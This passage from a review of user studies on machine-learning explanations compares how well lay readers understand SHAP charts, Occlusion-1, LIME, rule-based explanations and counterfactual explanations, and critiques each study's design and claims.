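Readers may also find the baseline unhelpful. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) showed each of 438 people on Prolific, most of them not experts in machine learning, one of six kinds of explanation for a loan model. When the researchers asked which elements had helped them understand it, 16 people put the baseline among the most helpful and 52 put it among the least helpful.

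The waterfall plot had a small advantage over bars on direction and additivity when it was the second chart a person saw, after they had answered nine questions about contributions using another chart. Someone who reads such plots every week might therefore gain a little from the waterfall, but a loan applicant who sees one chart once probably would not.

Overall, accuracy was about six percentage points lower with force plots than with bars. The chance of a correct answer fell to about 77 percent for questions about importance and 40 percent for additivity, but stayed at 44 percent for direction. People also took longer to answer the importance questions and rated the force plot as less informative.

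The gap disappeared when the force plot came second, so a little practice with another chart may close it. That would fit the results of *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, where everyone completed a tutorial first and the force plot scored 38.7 for comprehension, almost the same as the waterfall plot's 39.7. Collaris and colleagues add that their force plot ran horizontally while the other two charts listed features from top to bottom, so its layout could explain part of the difference.

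They recommend avoiding force plots and, more tentatively, using bar charts. The evidence supports both recommendations for readers who need to pick out and compare contributions, at least if they are as well educated as these participants. It does not show that any of the charts helped people understand the model, because no group answered without a chart and nobody had to predict the price of a new house.

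### What happens if a feature increases

Participants did worst when asked what would happen to the predicted price if a particular feature increased. They could answer that the price would rise, fall or stay the same, or that they could not tell. The last answer was correct, but 91 percent said the price would rise or fall.

A SHAP contribution compares a feature's actual value with its background values, so it does not show whether the output would rise or fall if that value changed. Suppose a house has four rooms when the average house has six, and the bar for rooms is −$20,000. The bar is negative because the house has few rooms, and a reader who took it to mean that rooms lower the price would be wrong. A fifth room would probably raise the predicted price. But if the model treats four and five rooms alike and raises the price only at six, a fifth room would not change the prediction.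 *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes the general point with a hypothetical doctor, whose intuitive readings of SHAP values depend on assumptions about the model that may not hold.

Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants relied on the common-sense idea that crime is bad for house prices, and so concluded that a higher crime rate would lower the prediction. This may well be true of the model, which learned from real houses. It is still over-interpretation, because the chart does not support it, and the same reasoning would give wrong answers when a model has learned something odd, which is when an explanation is most useful.

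People could also have made the same mistake by simply reading the direction from the bar. The researchers did not ask for reasons, so the study does not distinguish between the two explanations. Hiding the feature names, as Jalali and colleagues did, would have helped to tell them apart. The quiz may also have encouraged the error, because the chart contained the answer to every other question and people had reason to expect it to contain this one.

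Still, 91 percent is too many to attribute to the wording alone, and other researchers have found something similar. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people, who mostly read explanations correctly but made assumptions when information they wanted was missing.

A question this hard also lowers the average for its group. If 60 percent of people answered each of three direction questions correctly and 9 percent answered the fourth correctly, the average would be 47 percent.

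The unusual additivity question asked for a "minimal set" of features that would put the price above a given amount, with a tick box for each of the 12 features. Only one of the 4,096 possible answers counted as correct. Many people seem to have missed the word "minimal", as 52 percent gave an answer that would have been right without it, which is comparable to their results on the other additivity questions. The published scores therefore understate how well people could add up contributions. The comparison between the charts still holds, because the main findings did not change when the researchers left out both unusual questions.

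### What a contribution means

People can find the longest bar in a chart without knowing what its length stands for. Rago, Palfi and colleagues tested these two abilities separately in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024, revised 2025). They used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and wrote descriptions of fictional patients. One is a 65-year-old woman who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and has difficulty swallowing. Her predicted risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer (cancer of the stomach or gullet) is 31.9 percent.

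For some patients, participants saw a bar chart of the six largest SHAP contributions, measured against a baseline of a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex. For other patients, they saw a simpler attribution called Occlusion-1, which shows how much the predicted risk would change if each feature alone returned to its baseline value. For example, without the difficulty swallowing, the woman's predicted risk would drop by 30.8 percentage points, to about 1 percent.

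In the loan example, Occlusion-1 would give −4 for income and −6 for debt, where SHAP gives −5 and −7. Occlusion-1's figures are the real changes in the model's score, which a reader might wrongly expect SHAP's bars to show. However, Occlusion-1's figures may not add up to the total. The woman's six figures add up to 108 percentage points, more than three times her total risk, because several of her features raise the risk much more together than they would separately.

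The participants were 94 members of the public, recruited through Prolific, and 69 medical students at British universities. Only two people in each group had ever used a medical AI tool. Everyone saw four patients, two with the SHAP chart and two with Occlusion-1. Half of the participants got Occlusion-1 as a chart and half got it as written sentences. They named the most important feature for each patient and rated how well they understood the explanation, from 0 to 10. Then, on a new page, they chose from four descriptions of what a feature's percentage meant.

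| | Members of the public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Named the top feature for at least three of four patients | 72% | 86% |
| Recognised what a SHAP percentage means | about 32% | about 24% |
| Recognised what an Occlusion-1 percentage means | about 24% | about 39% |
| Own rating of understanding: SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Own rating of understanding: Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
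| Own rating of understanding: Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

With SHAP, neither group picked the correct description from four options reliably more often than the 25 percent expected from guessing. This is a poor result, because the correct description closely paraphrased a note above the chart on the previous page. The note explained that a percentage was an indicative importance "aggregated over various combinations of values for other features".

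The answer options may explain part of the difficulty. One wrong option described the percentage as the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature, which is close to how people loosely describe Shapley values. Choosing it is a smaller mistake than choosing either of the other two wrong options. But Occlusion-1 has a much simpler definition, and the public did no better with it. Only the medical students beat chance on Occlusion-1, and the difference between the two methods was not significant in either group. Rago and colleagues accept that the task may have been too hard. They also point out that the descriptions were simple, so the low scores cast doubt on how well people understand feature attributions in general.

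Participants nevertheless rated their own understanding slightly above the middle of the scale. If a doctor asks patients whether they understand such a chart, they may well say yes, and their answers to a question about the most important feature would seem to confirm it.

### Sentences, labels and colours

Both the public and the medical students said they understood the written version of Occlusion-1 better than the SHAP chart. The written version had lines such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%", each with the baseline value in brackets. The experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations should offer under European data protection law, found the SHAP plot confusing, and one thought plain text would suit the average consumer better.

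The comparison between Occlusion-1 text and the SHAP chart changes both the method and the format. Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP in words because they could not think of a wording that was both faithful to the calculation and easy to grasp. Their other comparisons partly separate the effects of method and format. When both methods appeared as charts, people's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly. When Occlusion-1 appeared in both formats, the public rated the text about one point higher than the chart, though with a wide margin of error, while the medical students showed no preference. Format seems to have mattered more than method for the public, but a written version of SHAP could still be as confusing as the chart.

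Rago and colleagues pooled the chart and text versions of Occlusion-1 when they analysed the definition question, so it is unknown whether the text improved objective comprehension.

A designer can also keep the chart and change how it presents each contribution. Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, tried two such changes on explanations of loan decisions and music recommendations. The first, positive framing, always measures contributions towards the outcome the user wants. For example, it presents a debt as −7 points towards approval rather than 7 points towards refusal, even when the model turns the applicant down. The second adds a label in words, such as "this feature leads to +5% eligibility", so that readers do not have to work out what a bar to the left or right means.

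Participants rated positively framed explanations as easier to understand, even when the prediction was negative. When labels were added, the framing of the chart no longer mattered, although positive labels were rated higher than negative ones. These ratings measure how clear people found each version, so they don't establish whether anyone understood more. Labelling a feature as one that "leads to" more eligibility might even encourage readers to believe that increasing the feature would help, the same inference that 91 percent of participants made about house prices.

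Other studies have found only a loose connection between ratings and understanding. Collaris and colleagues found that people who thought a chart was more informative tended to answer more questions correctly, whereas Hase and Bansal found no evidence of such a link. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, the correlation between how well people thought they understood and how well they did was 0.33, which means that their self-assessments accounted for about 11% of the variation in their scores.

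SHAP's default colours raise the same framing problem. Red for an increase suits a cancer risk, where a higher number is bad, but for a loan a higher number usually means approval. Participants in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* found it counterintuitive that red stood for positive contributions and blue for negative ones. They also named colour as the most helpful element more often than any other, so colours that suggest the wrong meaning could seriously mislead readers.

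### Does training help?

Collaris and colleagues had participants rate their knowledge of machine learning, regression and explainable AI on scales from none to demonstrated expertise. In the two experiments combined, people who reported knowing more found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. This suggests that lack of background is not the only reason non-specialists find the charts hard. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points for each step in the researchers' measure of knowledge. The first experiment on its own did not show this drop, and the researchers do not explain it. Among Jalali and colleagues' LIME users, the more experienced ones also scored lower, apparently because they hurried.

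Familiarity with charts made no difference to the scores either. The researchers also measured how much people enjoy hard thinking, using statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Those who enjoyed it more did somewhat better on the additivity questions with a bar chart but not with a waterfall plot, and no group of readers clearly benefited from the waterfall plot.

A much smaller Brazilian study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Visual Representations of SHAP Values* (Moreira Cunha and Barbosa, 2024), tested people with a background in mathematics or statistics and at least intermediate knowledge of machine learning, and also concluded that SHAP's charts could confuse even them. The master's dissertation that followed, *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Cunha, 2025), gives the details.

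The 11 participants predicted how a model would classify patients. The patients were real women, some of them with diabetes, but the questionnaire presented them as extraterrestrials with an unknown disease so that nobody could rely on medical knowledge. The model had misclassified half of the cases. Participants first made predictions without an explanation, then with one of three SHAP charts, and then with the chart and a written guide to reading it.

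| Chart | Correct predictions | Answers given with high confidence | Answers given with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall plot | 25% | 42% | 17% |
| Bar chart | 40.6% | 42% | 36% |
| Beeswarm plot, which shows contributions for many cases at once | 37.5% | 26% | 48% |

People who saw the waterfall plot were the most likely to be wrong, even though they were the least likely to feel unsure. Only three or four people saw each chart, and the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, it would be worrying in a hospital or a bank.

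Accuracy was 50 percent without an explanation, 59 percent with a chart and 9 percent with the chart and the written guide. The drop cannot be attributed to the guide. No participant answered either of the two new cases in the last round correctly, whichever chart they had, and participants may have been tired by then. Some also said they did not know whether to give the true diagnosis or the model's.

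### Redesigning the charts

Some of these problems look like simple design faults, and Collaris and colleagues tested in their second experiment whether correcting them would help. SHAP's waterfall plot starts at the bottom, although most people read downwards, and its force plot puts positive contributions on the left, where other charts put negative ones. The researchers flipped the waterfall plot so that it started at the top and moved the force plot's positive contributions to the right.

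Neither change brought a notable gain. People in the second experiment did a little worse on the importance questions than those in the first, even with the bar chart, which had not changed. The most likely reason is that the two groups differed slightly. The force plot's disadvantage seemed smaller after the redesign, but the evidence for that was weak.

Cunha went further and designed new charts from scratch with three researchers in information visualisation. Over individual sessions and a joint one, they produced four charts for explaining a loan decision. The first was a bar chart of SHAP values, with positive contributions in blue and negative ones in red. The other three put the applicant in context. One marked the applicant's income, credit score and other values on histograms of everyone in the training data. Another showed where the model had been right and wrong in the past, which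 SHAP's own charts don't show. The last showed which ranges of a feature tended to count for or against approval.

Fifteen people tried to predict the model's decisions. Seven had only the questionnaire, five were students who had received an introduction to the charts, and three were the researchers who had designed them. All but one had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and most described their knowledge of machine learning as intermediate. They got 14 of 60 predictions right without the charts (23.3 percent) and 17 of 60 with them (28.3 percent).

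Random guessing would have got about half of the answers right, since the model could only approve or reject a loan. Cunha had again chosen cases so that the model was wrong on half, so judging the applicants sensibly would also have produced a score of around 50 percent. Something else about the cases or the task must have misled people, and a difference of three answers is very weak evidence about the charts.

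Participants complained that some of the charts repeated each other and that the order of the features changed from chart to chart. Several wanted written explanations alongside the charts. Even so, when Cunha showed them the new set next to SHAP's own charts, 57 percent found the new set more understandable and 29 percent preferred SHAP's. Sixty percent found the new set more trustworthy, and 20 percent chose SHAP's. The questionnaire omitted the source of each set, but three of the 15 people voting had designed one of the sets.

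## Experiments on counterfactual explanations

Much of the enthusiasm for counterfactual explanations comes from psychology. People often imagine how an event could have turned out differently, especially after a disappointment, so it seems natural to explain a refused loan by describing what would have led to approval. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, note that researchers often call counterfactuals intuitive for this reason, although findings about the counterfactuals people imagine may not apply to those a program generates.

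For years, most papers on counterfactual explanations did not test whether people could use them. By 2022 researchers had proposed more than 100 ways of generating counterfactuals, according to Warren and colleagues, who cite a review of 117 papers. Only 21 percent of those papers included any tests with users, and about 7 percent tested specific properties of the proposed method. Kuhl and colleagues cite the same review but say that one in three papers included user tests.

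### A drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues ran one of the larger early tests, a drink-driving experiment with 127 volunteers. The simulated app used a standard formula rather than a trained model, with five features: gender, weight, units of alcohol, length of the drinking session, and whether the person's stomach was full.

After each guess in the training phase, participants saw the app's decision in one of three forms. The counterfactual group were told, for example, that Sarah would have been under the limit if she had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group were told that Sarah was over the limit because she drank 4 units. The control group were told only that she was over the limit. All three groups saw 40 drinkers with feedback and then another 40 without it.

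Across both phases, the counterfactual group judged 63.6 percent of drinkers correctly, the causal group 61.4 percent and the control group 59.0 percent. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups, about two extra correct answers in 40, was statistically significant. Half of the drinkers were over the limit, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent, and no group learned the app's behaviour very well.

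The counterfactual gave participants a new fact, a value on the other side of the limit, while the causal sentence only pointed to a number they could already see in the table. Yet the two groups' scores were too close to tell apart. If counterfactuals suited human reasoning especially well, the counterfactual group should have scored clearly higher. That group did report more satisfaction and trust.

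The type of feature mattered more than the type of explanation. Participants did better on gender, which had two categories, than on weight or drinking time, which vary continuously. With practice they improved only on the two categorical features, gender and stomach. The continuous features may have been harder because they had more values to keep track of, 36 for weight and 60 for drinking time. Warren and colleagues recommend that programs use categorical features rather than continuous ones when either is possible. But the same pattern appeared in the control group, which saw no explanations. It shows that people learn rules about two categories more easily, not necessarily that they understand counterfactuals about them better.

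### Exact values and ranges

Most numbers in a loan application are continuous, and a counterfactual can give an exact target or a range for each. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared these two formats in a study of 252 members of the public in the United States. A little over half had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers did not select participants for technical knowledge, and those who reported more technical knowledge did not score higher.

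Participants imagined that a bank's model had refused them a loan. The model used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. Half of the participants saw point-based counterfactuals (e.g. a monthly income of $854) and half saw region-based ones (e.g. a monthly income between $412 and $1,013). The program that generated the regions guaranteed that the model would approve any application with all four values inside their ranges. Within each half, one group saw the information as a table of numbers, one as sentences and one as marks on number lines.

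After some training, everyone answered 12 questions, four of each type:

1. Which of two changes is more likely to get the application approved, or would neither help?
2. Will the model accept or reject this new application?
3. The model has now approved your application. Which feature, if it changed slightly, would be most likely to lead to a rejection?

| Average score | Exact values | Ranges |
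|---|---|---|
| Objective comprehension, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Subjective comprehension, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Predictions made with high confidence, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

Few changes to an explanation have made this much difference to people's scores. People given ranges scored higher than people given exact values on all three types of question. Random guessing would get about 4.3 questions right, if a prediction counted as correct whenever it fell on the right side of the scale, so people given exact values got only about one more question right than a guesser would.

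The format had no detectable effect on objective or subjective comprehension, but it affected speed. People took an average of 6.0 minutes to answer the questions with number lines and 8.2 minutes with sentences, probably because they had to search the text for each value. They took 7.0 minutes with tables, which was not clearly different from either. All three formats used the same colours and layout, so a bolder design might have made more difference.

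People who rated their own understanding higher, or answered more confidently, also tended to score higher. VanNostrand and colleagues see this as a sign that people can judge how well they understand counterfactuals. However, they analyzed everyone together, and ranges raised all three measures, so the correlation could come partly from the difference between the two halves of the study rather than from people's ability to judge their own understanding.

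### Why a near match can fail

Participants' comments help explain the low scores with exact values. Of the 125 people who saw exact values, 45 described judging applications by how close they were to the stated values. One looked for numbers that were "close enough".

This is over-interpretation, because a point-based counterfactual guarantees approval only for the exact values it gives. In the loan example, one counterfactual was a debt of 8 with an income of 30, which scores exactly 38, the pass mark. An applicant with a debt of 8 and an income of 29 is very close to that point but scores 37.4, so the lender refuses. An applicant with a debt of 2 and an income of 30 is much further away but scores 47, so the lender approves. Near misses like the first are common when a program looks for the smallest change that works, because the result lies at the edge of approval, where a small slip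 in the wrong direction leads to refusal.

Only 14 of the 127 people shown ranges relied on closeness, while 59 described checking whether each value fell inside its range. For the third type of question, 42 looked for the value with the least room to spare within its range.

Ranges can mislead people in a different way, by making them think that any application outside the ranges will be rejected. For the example lender, "an income between 30 and 40 and a debt of 8 or less" is a correct region, since the lender approves everyone inside it. But the lender also approves an income of 36 with a debt of 10, which is outside the region. A reader who made this mistake might give up on a loan they could have had. Some participants assumed that an application meeting most of the ranges was fairly likely to succeed. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but approval is guaranteed only for applications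 that meet all of them.

### Better understanding or more information?

VanNostrand and colleagues acknowledge that a region contains all the information in a point and more, and their questions relied heavily on the extra information. For the third type of question, they took an application that satisfied the explanation and moved one value close to the end of its approved range. Participants given ranges could read the answer from the explanation, but those given exact values could not tell where the range ended. Predicting the outcome for a new application also requires some knowledge of outcomes near the stated point. Even for the first type, participants wrote of choosing the "nearest" value, which suggests that the options did not always match the point exactly.

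Someone could therefore fully understand a point-based counterfactual and its limits and still have to guess many of the answers. The score of 5.46 reflects the information missing from exact values at least as much as any difficulty in reading them.

The result still matters to loan applicants, who need to know how much slack they have. It is a good reason to give people ranges when a program can guarantee them, but weak evidence that people find ranges easier to understand. Testing that would require questions that people can answer from either kind of explanation, or a comparison in which several exact points give about as much information as a range.

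VanNostrand and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Clara Bove and colleagues in which non-experts in a loan scenario saw either one counterfactual or several, presented on cards. Those who saw several did better on both objective and subjective comprehension. This supports the advice from Wachter and colleagues to give people more than one counterfactual. It also fits the idea that additional information raises scores, whether as a range or a set of examples.

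### Ranges without the answers in them

A range should be less of an advantage when participants cannot answer the questions by looking at it. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) set harder questions of this kind in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. Their 236 participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, nearly all of them graduates, who needed no knowledge of AI to take part. The model predicted Dutch house prices from ten features.

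One group saw no explanations, and the others saw SHAP contributions, point-based counterfactuals or interval-based counterfactuals, which are the same as region-based ones. Each counterfactual described changes that would lower the predicted price by 50,000. The experiment had three parts:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the model's prediction, with an explanation in three of the groups, and estimated the true price.
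2. For another 20 houses, they estimated both the true price and the model's prediction before seeing either. They then saw the right answers and the explanation.
3. For 30 more houses, they chose whether to let the model estimate the price or to do it themselves. Half of these houses had three features hidden.

In the first part, people with intervals made significantly smaller errors than people with no explanation. In the second, a forward simulation test, no group predicted the model's output or the true price significantly better than another. In the third, people with intervals chose the model more often than the control group, but only when they could see all the features.

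Röber and colleagues overstate their results when they describe intervals as clearly superior to the other explanations, since they also report that the three types did not differ significantly from each other. Compared with no explanation, the estimated reduction in error was 0.164 standard deviations with intervals, 0.123 with exact values and 0.097 with SHAP. Only the reduction with intervals was statistically significant, but it was only 0.041 standard deviations larger than the reduction with exact values.

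The first part may not have measured understanding either. Participants could see the model's prediction, which was generally more accurate than people's own estimates. Those who stayed closer to it would therefore have tended to do better, whether or not they understood why the model had made it. This explanation is more likely given that the interval group had no advantage in the second part and was more willing to hand over the task in the third.

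The two studies suggest that ranges mainly help people answer questions about the ranges themselves. VanNostrand and colleagues asked such questions and found a very large gain, while Röber and colleagues asked people to work out how a model would price a new house and found no gain.

The counterfactuals were also poorly suited to the task, because knowing how a house could lose 50,000 of its predicted value does little to help people estimate its price. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed counterfactuals for estimating prices, based on how estate agents value property. The explanation starts from a similar house with a known price and changes one feature at a time until it matches the house being valued, showing how the price changes at each step.

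For the refused loan, the steps from the baseline case could lower the score from 44 to 38 for income and then from 38 to 32 for debt. The result looks like a waterfall plot, but the middle score of 38 is an actual output of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that users made more accurate estimates with these steps than with similar houses alone or with straight-line adjustments. But as in the Shapley calculation, the size of each step depends on the order, so a step is not a fixed value for its feature.

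### The Alien Zoo

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl et al., 2022) introduced a game about feeding aliens, designed so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. In each of 12 rounds, players choose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model determines how much the pack of aliens grows or shrinks. After every second round, players review their last two choices. Players in the counterfactual group also see, for each choice, a slightly different meal that would have produced a better result.

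The first two experiments used experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one, with 39 players, the pack's growth depended on a combination of three plants. The pack could not fall below two aliens, and no player without counterfactuals had more than two by the last round. Players with counterfactuals increased their packs. In the other experiment, with 43 players and a simpler rule involving two plants, some people learned without help, but those with counterfactuals were significantly ahead from the fifth round on.

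These gains may not reflect better understanding, though they look far more impressive than two extra correct answers about drinkers. Each counterfactual in this game is also a better move, so a player can improve by copying one suggestion after another without working out the rule. The players never had to manage without counterfactuals, whereas participants in the drink-driving study did in its second phase.

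With the three-plant rule, players who had seen counterfactuals were better at naming the plants that mattered, classifying 3.0 of the five correctly compared with 1.9 in the control group. With the two-plant rule, the scores were 3.2 and 3.0, which is not a significant difference, even though the counterfactual group had grown much larger packs. Counterfactuals seem to have taught people something about the rule when it was too hard to discover alone. When the rule was easier, they improved people's choices without noticeably improving their ability to say which plants mattered.

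Kuhl and colleagues contrast their results with those of a 2009 experiment, in which "what if" explanations of an abstract system gave people no advantage. They suggest that people learn more from active play than from looking through a series of explanations. That may be right, but the earlier experiment also had a separate test phase, in which people no longer had a suggestion to copy.

Copying a suggestion may be enough for a decision subject such as a loan applicant, who can follow a good one without knowing how the model works. The game is a reasonable test of whether suggestions lead to better results, but a weaker test of whether people would notice a bad suggestion.

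### Which counterfactual to show

Later versions of the game compared different kinds of counterfactual. *For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) compared four groups: players who learned what would have been better, players who learned what would have been worse, players who saw one of each, and players who had no explanations. The researchers analysed data from 158 players recruited through Prolific.

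Players who saw better meals did best. Those who saw one better and one worse meal came next, and beat the control group, which saw no explanations, in the last five rounds. Those who saw only worse meals did no better than the control group. Players' ratings of the feedback, however, did not differ significantly between the groups.

The researchers suggest that explanations work best when they match what people are trying to do, which psychologists call regulatory fit. A simpler reason is that the two kinds of counterfactual are not equally useful. A counterfactual that beats the player's last choice gives them a meal to try next, while one that is slightly worse rules out only one of the game's 16,807 possible meals. Players who saw one of each had middling results, which fits this account because they received half as many useful suggestions. In lending, the equivalent of the worse counterfactual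 would be telling a successful applicant how they could have been refused. That might be worth knowing for someone about to take on more debt, but it won't help them improve their application.

The smallest change that works can produce unrealistic values, such as the grade averages of −1.6 that Wachter and colleagues got from their first search. Many programs therefore allow only plausible counterfactuals, for example by choosing them from real cases in the training data. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested this restriction with another version of the game. They expected it to help players learn.

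Contrary to expectation, the 40 players who saw the closest counterfactuals ended with larger packs than the 34 who saw plausible ones, although the difference was significant only in the last two rounds. The two groups identified the important plants about equally well and found the explanations equally helpful. The plausible meals tended to differ more from what the player had chosen, so it was probably harder to see which change had mattered.

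A bank should not drop its plausibility requirement on the basis of this result. The players knew nothing about aliens, so every meal was equally believable to them and realism could not help. Loan applicants do need realistic advice, because a suggestion that no real person could follow is useless, however small the change. The disadvantage of changing many things at once may still apply to loans. Quality checks also excluded a quarter of the 100 original participants, most often for giving the same kind of answer throughout the survey or game.

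*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) adapted the game to let people influence the counterfactuals they received. Players looked after a single alien and had limited time to gather plants. The study compared players who received explanations from UFCE or DiCE, two programs that take account of the user's input, with a control group that received none. Players with UFCE performed better, understood more and reported more satisfaction and trust. They also followed its suggestions more than players with DiCE followed theirs.

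The experiment doesn't show how much the users' input contributed. Both programs accepted input, so the experiment compared two ways of generating counterfactuals, and no group saw the same program's counterfactuals without giving input. Only 70 of the 101 participants provided usable data, and 24 of those were in the control group, which left 46 players across the two programs. Following suggestions more often is a good sign only if the suggestions are good, as they presumably were in this game.

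### Do counterfactuals suit human reasoning?

The experiments support part of this claim. People can read a counterfactual and act on it with little training, even in a domain they know nothing about. But despite the familiar form, more than a third of the people given exact values still assumed that a near match would do, and counterfactuals helped people only slightly in predicting a simple app's verdicts. Other results are also mixed. In a 2022 experiment by Dai and others, cited by Kuhl and colleagues, participants performed about equally well with counterfactuals and with plain descriptions of the outcome.

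The difficulty arises partly because the psychological research mostly concerns counterfactuals that people think of themselves. People tend to imagine undoing something unusual, recent or under their control, whereas a program chooses the counterfactual nearest to the original case by its measure of distance. Warren and colleagues also cite research showing that when people imagine how an accident could have been avoided, they do not spontaneously change continuous quantities such as time or speed. Counterfactual explanations of loan decisions usually involve continuous quantities.

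Counterfactuals are not obviously more natural than causal statements. In a study cited by Warren and colleagues, people who imagined a bad event came up with about twice as many causes as counterfactuals. Counterfactuals also take more effort to understand, because the reader must keep two situations in mind and compare them.

Many participants in the loan study noticed that the computer-generated counterfactuals differed from those a human would give. Some included advice to earn less and borrow more. The researchers had asked participants to set aside their expectations, but 69 of the 252 still expressed confusion about why the model required particular values. One wrote that the reason for the rejection was clear but the criteria did not make sense, and another suspected the lender of preferring poor customers whom it could keep in debt. These participants understood the advice but wanted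 a justification for it, which a counterfactual does not provide. Their suspicion was reasonable, since the explanations accurately described a strange model.

People also have their own ideas about which changes are small. In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 online workers preferred the counterfactual nearest by the usual measures in only 64 percent of cases. The researchers then studied 41 people in realistic credit scenarios over two days and built a model of their choices that predicted their preferences with 84 percent accuracy. The results support measuring distance by how hard each change would be for the person concerned. In the loan example, the program ranked cutting debt by 4 thousand as a smaller change than raising income by 15 thousand, but an applicant with no savings and a promotion on the way might well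 find the raise easier.

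## Experiments that compare the techniques with each other

A study of one technique cannot show whether another would have helped the same readers more. Jalali and colleagues compared LIME with SHAP, but both are feature attributions. Röber and colleagues compared SHAP with counterfactuals and found no significant difference between them. Five other studies, published between 2021 and 2026, compare feature attributions with counterfactuals, and most also include other kinds of explanation. No technique performed best in all five. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that, in the wider literature, some kinds of explanation have improved people's predictions of a model's output, while others brought no benefit or were associated with worse results.

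### Picking out the features a model used

*Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Delaunay, 2023), a doctoral thesis whose user study became a conference paper in 2025, contains the broadest comparison. The 280 participants were laypeople from Prolific with at least a high school education. Half judged people's risk of obesity from 15 features, such as family history and eating habits, and the other half judged American defendants' risk of reoffending from 8 features.

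Each task had seven groups of 20 people. Six groups saw LIME, rules or counterfactuals, either as a chart or as text, and a control group saw only the model's prediction. The rules came from Anchors, a program that looks for a short list of conditions that are enough to produce the model's output. One patient's rule was that a family history of obesity, an age between 23 and 26 and no physical activity lead to the prediction "obese" with 90 percent confidence.

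Participants worked through four cases. They guessed each person's risk category, saw the model's prediction with the explanation, and ticked the features they thought the model had used. They also rated their understanding and could change their guess. Delaunay scored the ticks in two ways. If *T* is the set of features a participant ticked and *E* is the set named in the explanation, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|T\cap E|}{|T|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap E|}{|E|}$$

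Precision falls when people tick features that the explanation did not name, and recall falls when they miss features that it did.

Rules gave the highest precision on the obesity task, with a median of 0.9. LIME's median was above 0.5 on both tasks. Counterfactuals scored about 0.3, no better than the control group. Recall differed between the techniques only on the obesity task, where people given any kind of explanation did better than the control group.

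The low precision for counterfactuals is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than it seems, because a counterfactual doesn't show whether other features also affected the prediction. Someone who ticks one of those features may be right about the model but still get a lower precision score. Delaunay acknowledges this problem and suggests that "what if" questions would suit the technique better.

The length of the explanation also affects the score. For one patient, LIME named five features, the rule three and the counterfactual two. Suppose someone ignores the explanation and uses common sense to tick family history, high-calorie food, eating between meals, calorie monitoring and physical activity. The same five ticks would earn these scores:

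| Explanation | Features named | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rule | 3 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |

A rule states that its conditions are enough, which gives readers a reason to stop ticking features. Length probably does not explain why rules succeeded, since the rule in this example was short too. LIME's result is more discouraging for anyone hoping to give charts to the public. Its bars show the features that counted, yet a large share of the features people ticked were not among them. Delaunay suggests that participants either distrusted the explanation or expected the model to be more complicated.

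On the obesity task, text gave better recall than charts for LIME and rules, while charts worked better for counterfactuals. Rago and colleagues likewise found that the public rated a written attribution above a chart. But when the obesity model had disagreed with people's first guess, charts raised their confidence in their final answer more than text did, even though text was better for finding the features with LIME. Whether people saw LIME, rules or counterfactuals had no detectable effect on their confidence in either task.

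People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with precision or recall. When asked what was good and bad about the explanation, some members of the control group did not seem to notice that they had not received one.

### Explaining an X-ray with another X-ray

Counterfactuals did much better in an experiment with images. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) used a neural network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They recruited 118 adults through an online job platform. Only eight had experience in health care, but 43 reported some experience with AI, so not all of them were non-specialists.

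The first group saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the five most important patches of the X-ray. The second saw heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that traces the output back through the network to the pixels. The third saw counterfactual images, made by a program that redraws the X-ray so that the model makes the opposite prediction. A slider blended the original X-ray into the explanation.

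Participants gave their own diagnosis for each of 12 X-rays and then predicted the model's. After each answer, they saw the model's diagnosis. The model was wrong on half of the X-rays.

People who saw counterfactual images predicted the verdicts far more accurately, scoring on average 1.55 standard deviations above the LIME group and 1.47 above the LRP group. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person with counterfactuals would have outscored more than nine in ten people with LIME. The counterfactual group was also more confident, but only in its correct predictions.

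Mertes and colleagues explain the result by the model's reliance on opacity, the cloudy appearance of an infected lung. Highlighting the area where a cloudy lung differs from a clear one does not show which of the two the model detected. The redrawn X-ray does, because the cloudiness appears or disappears as the slider moves.

However, part of the advantage may come from the test itself. The program always redraws the image towards the verdict the model did not give, so if clouds appear, the model must have judged the original lung healthy. Participants who noticed this could predict the verdicts without studying the X-rays, and the feedback after each answer gave them a chance to notice. The LIME and LRP explanations contained no clue this obvious.

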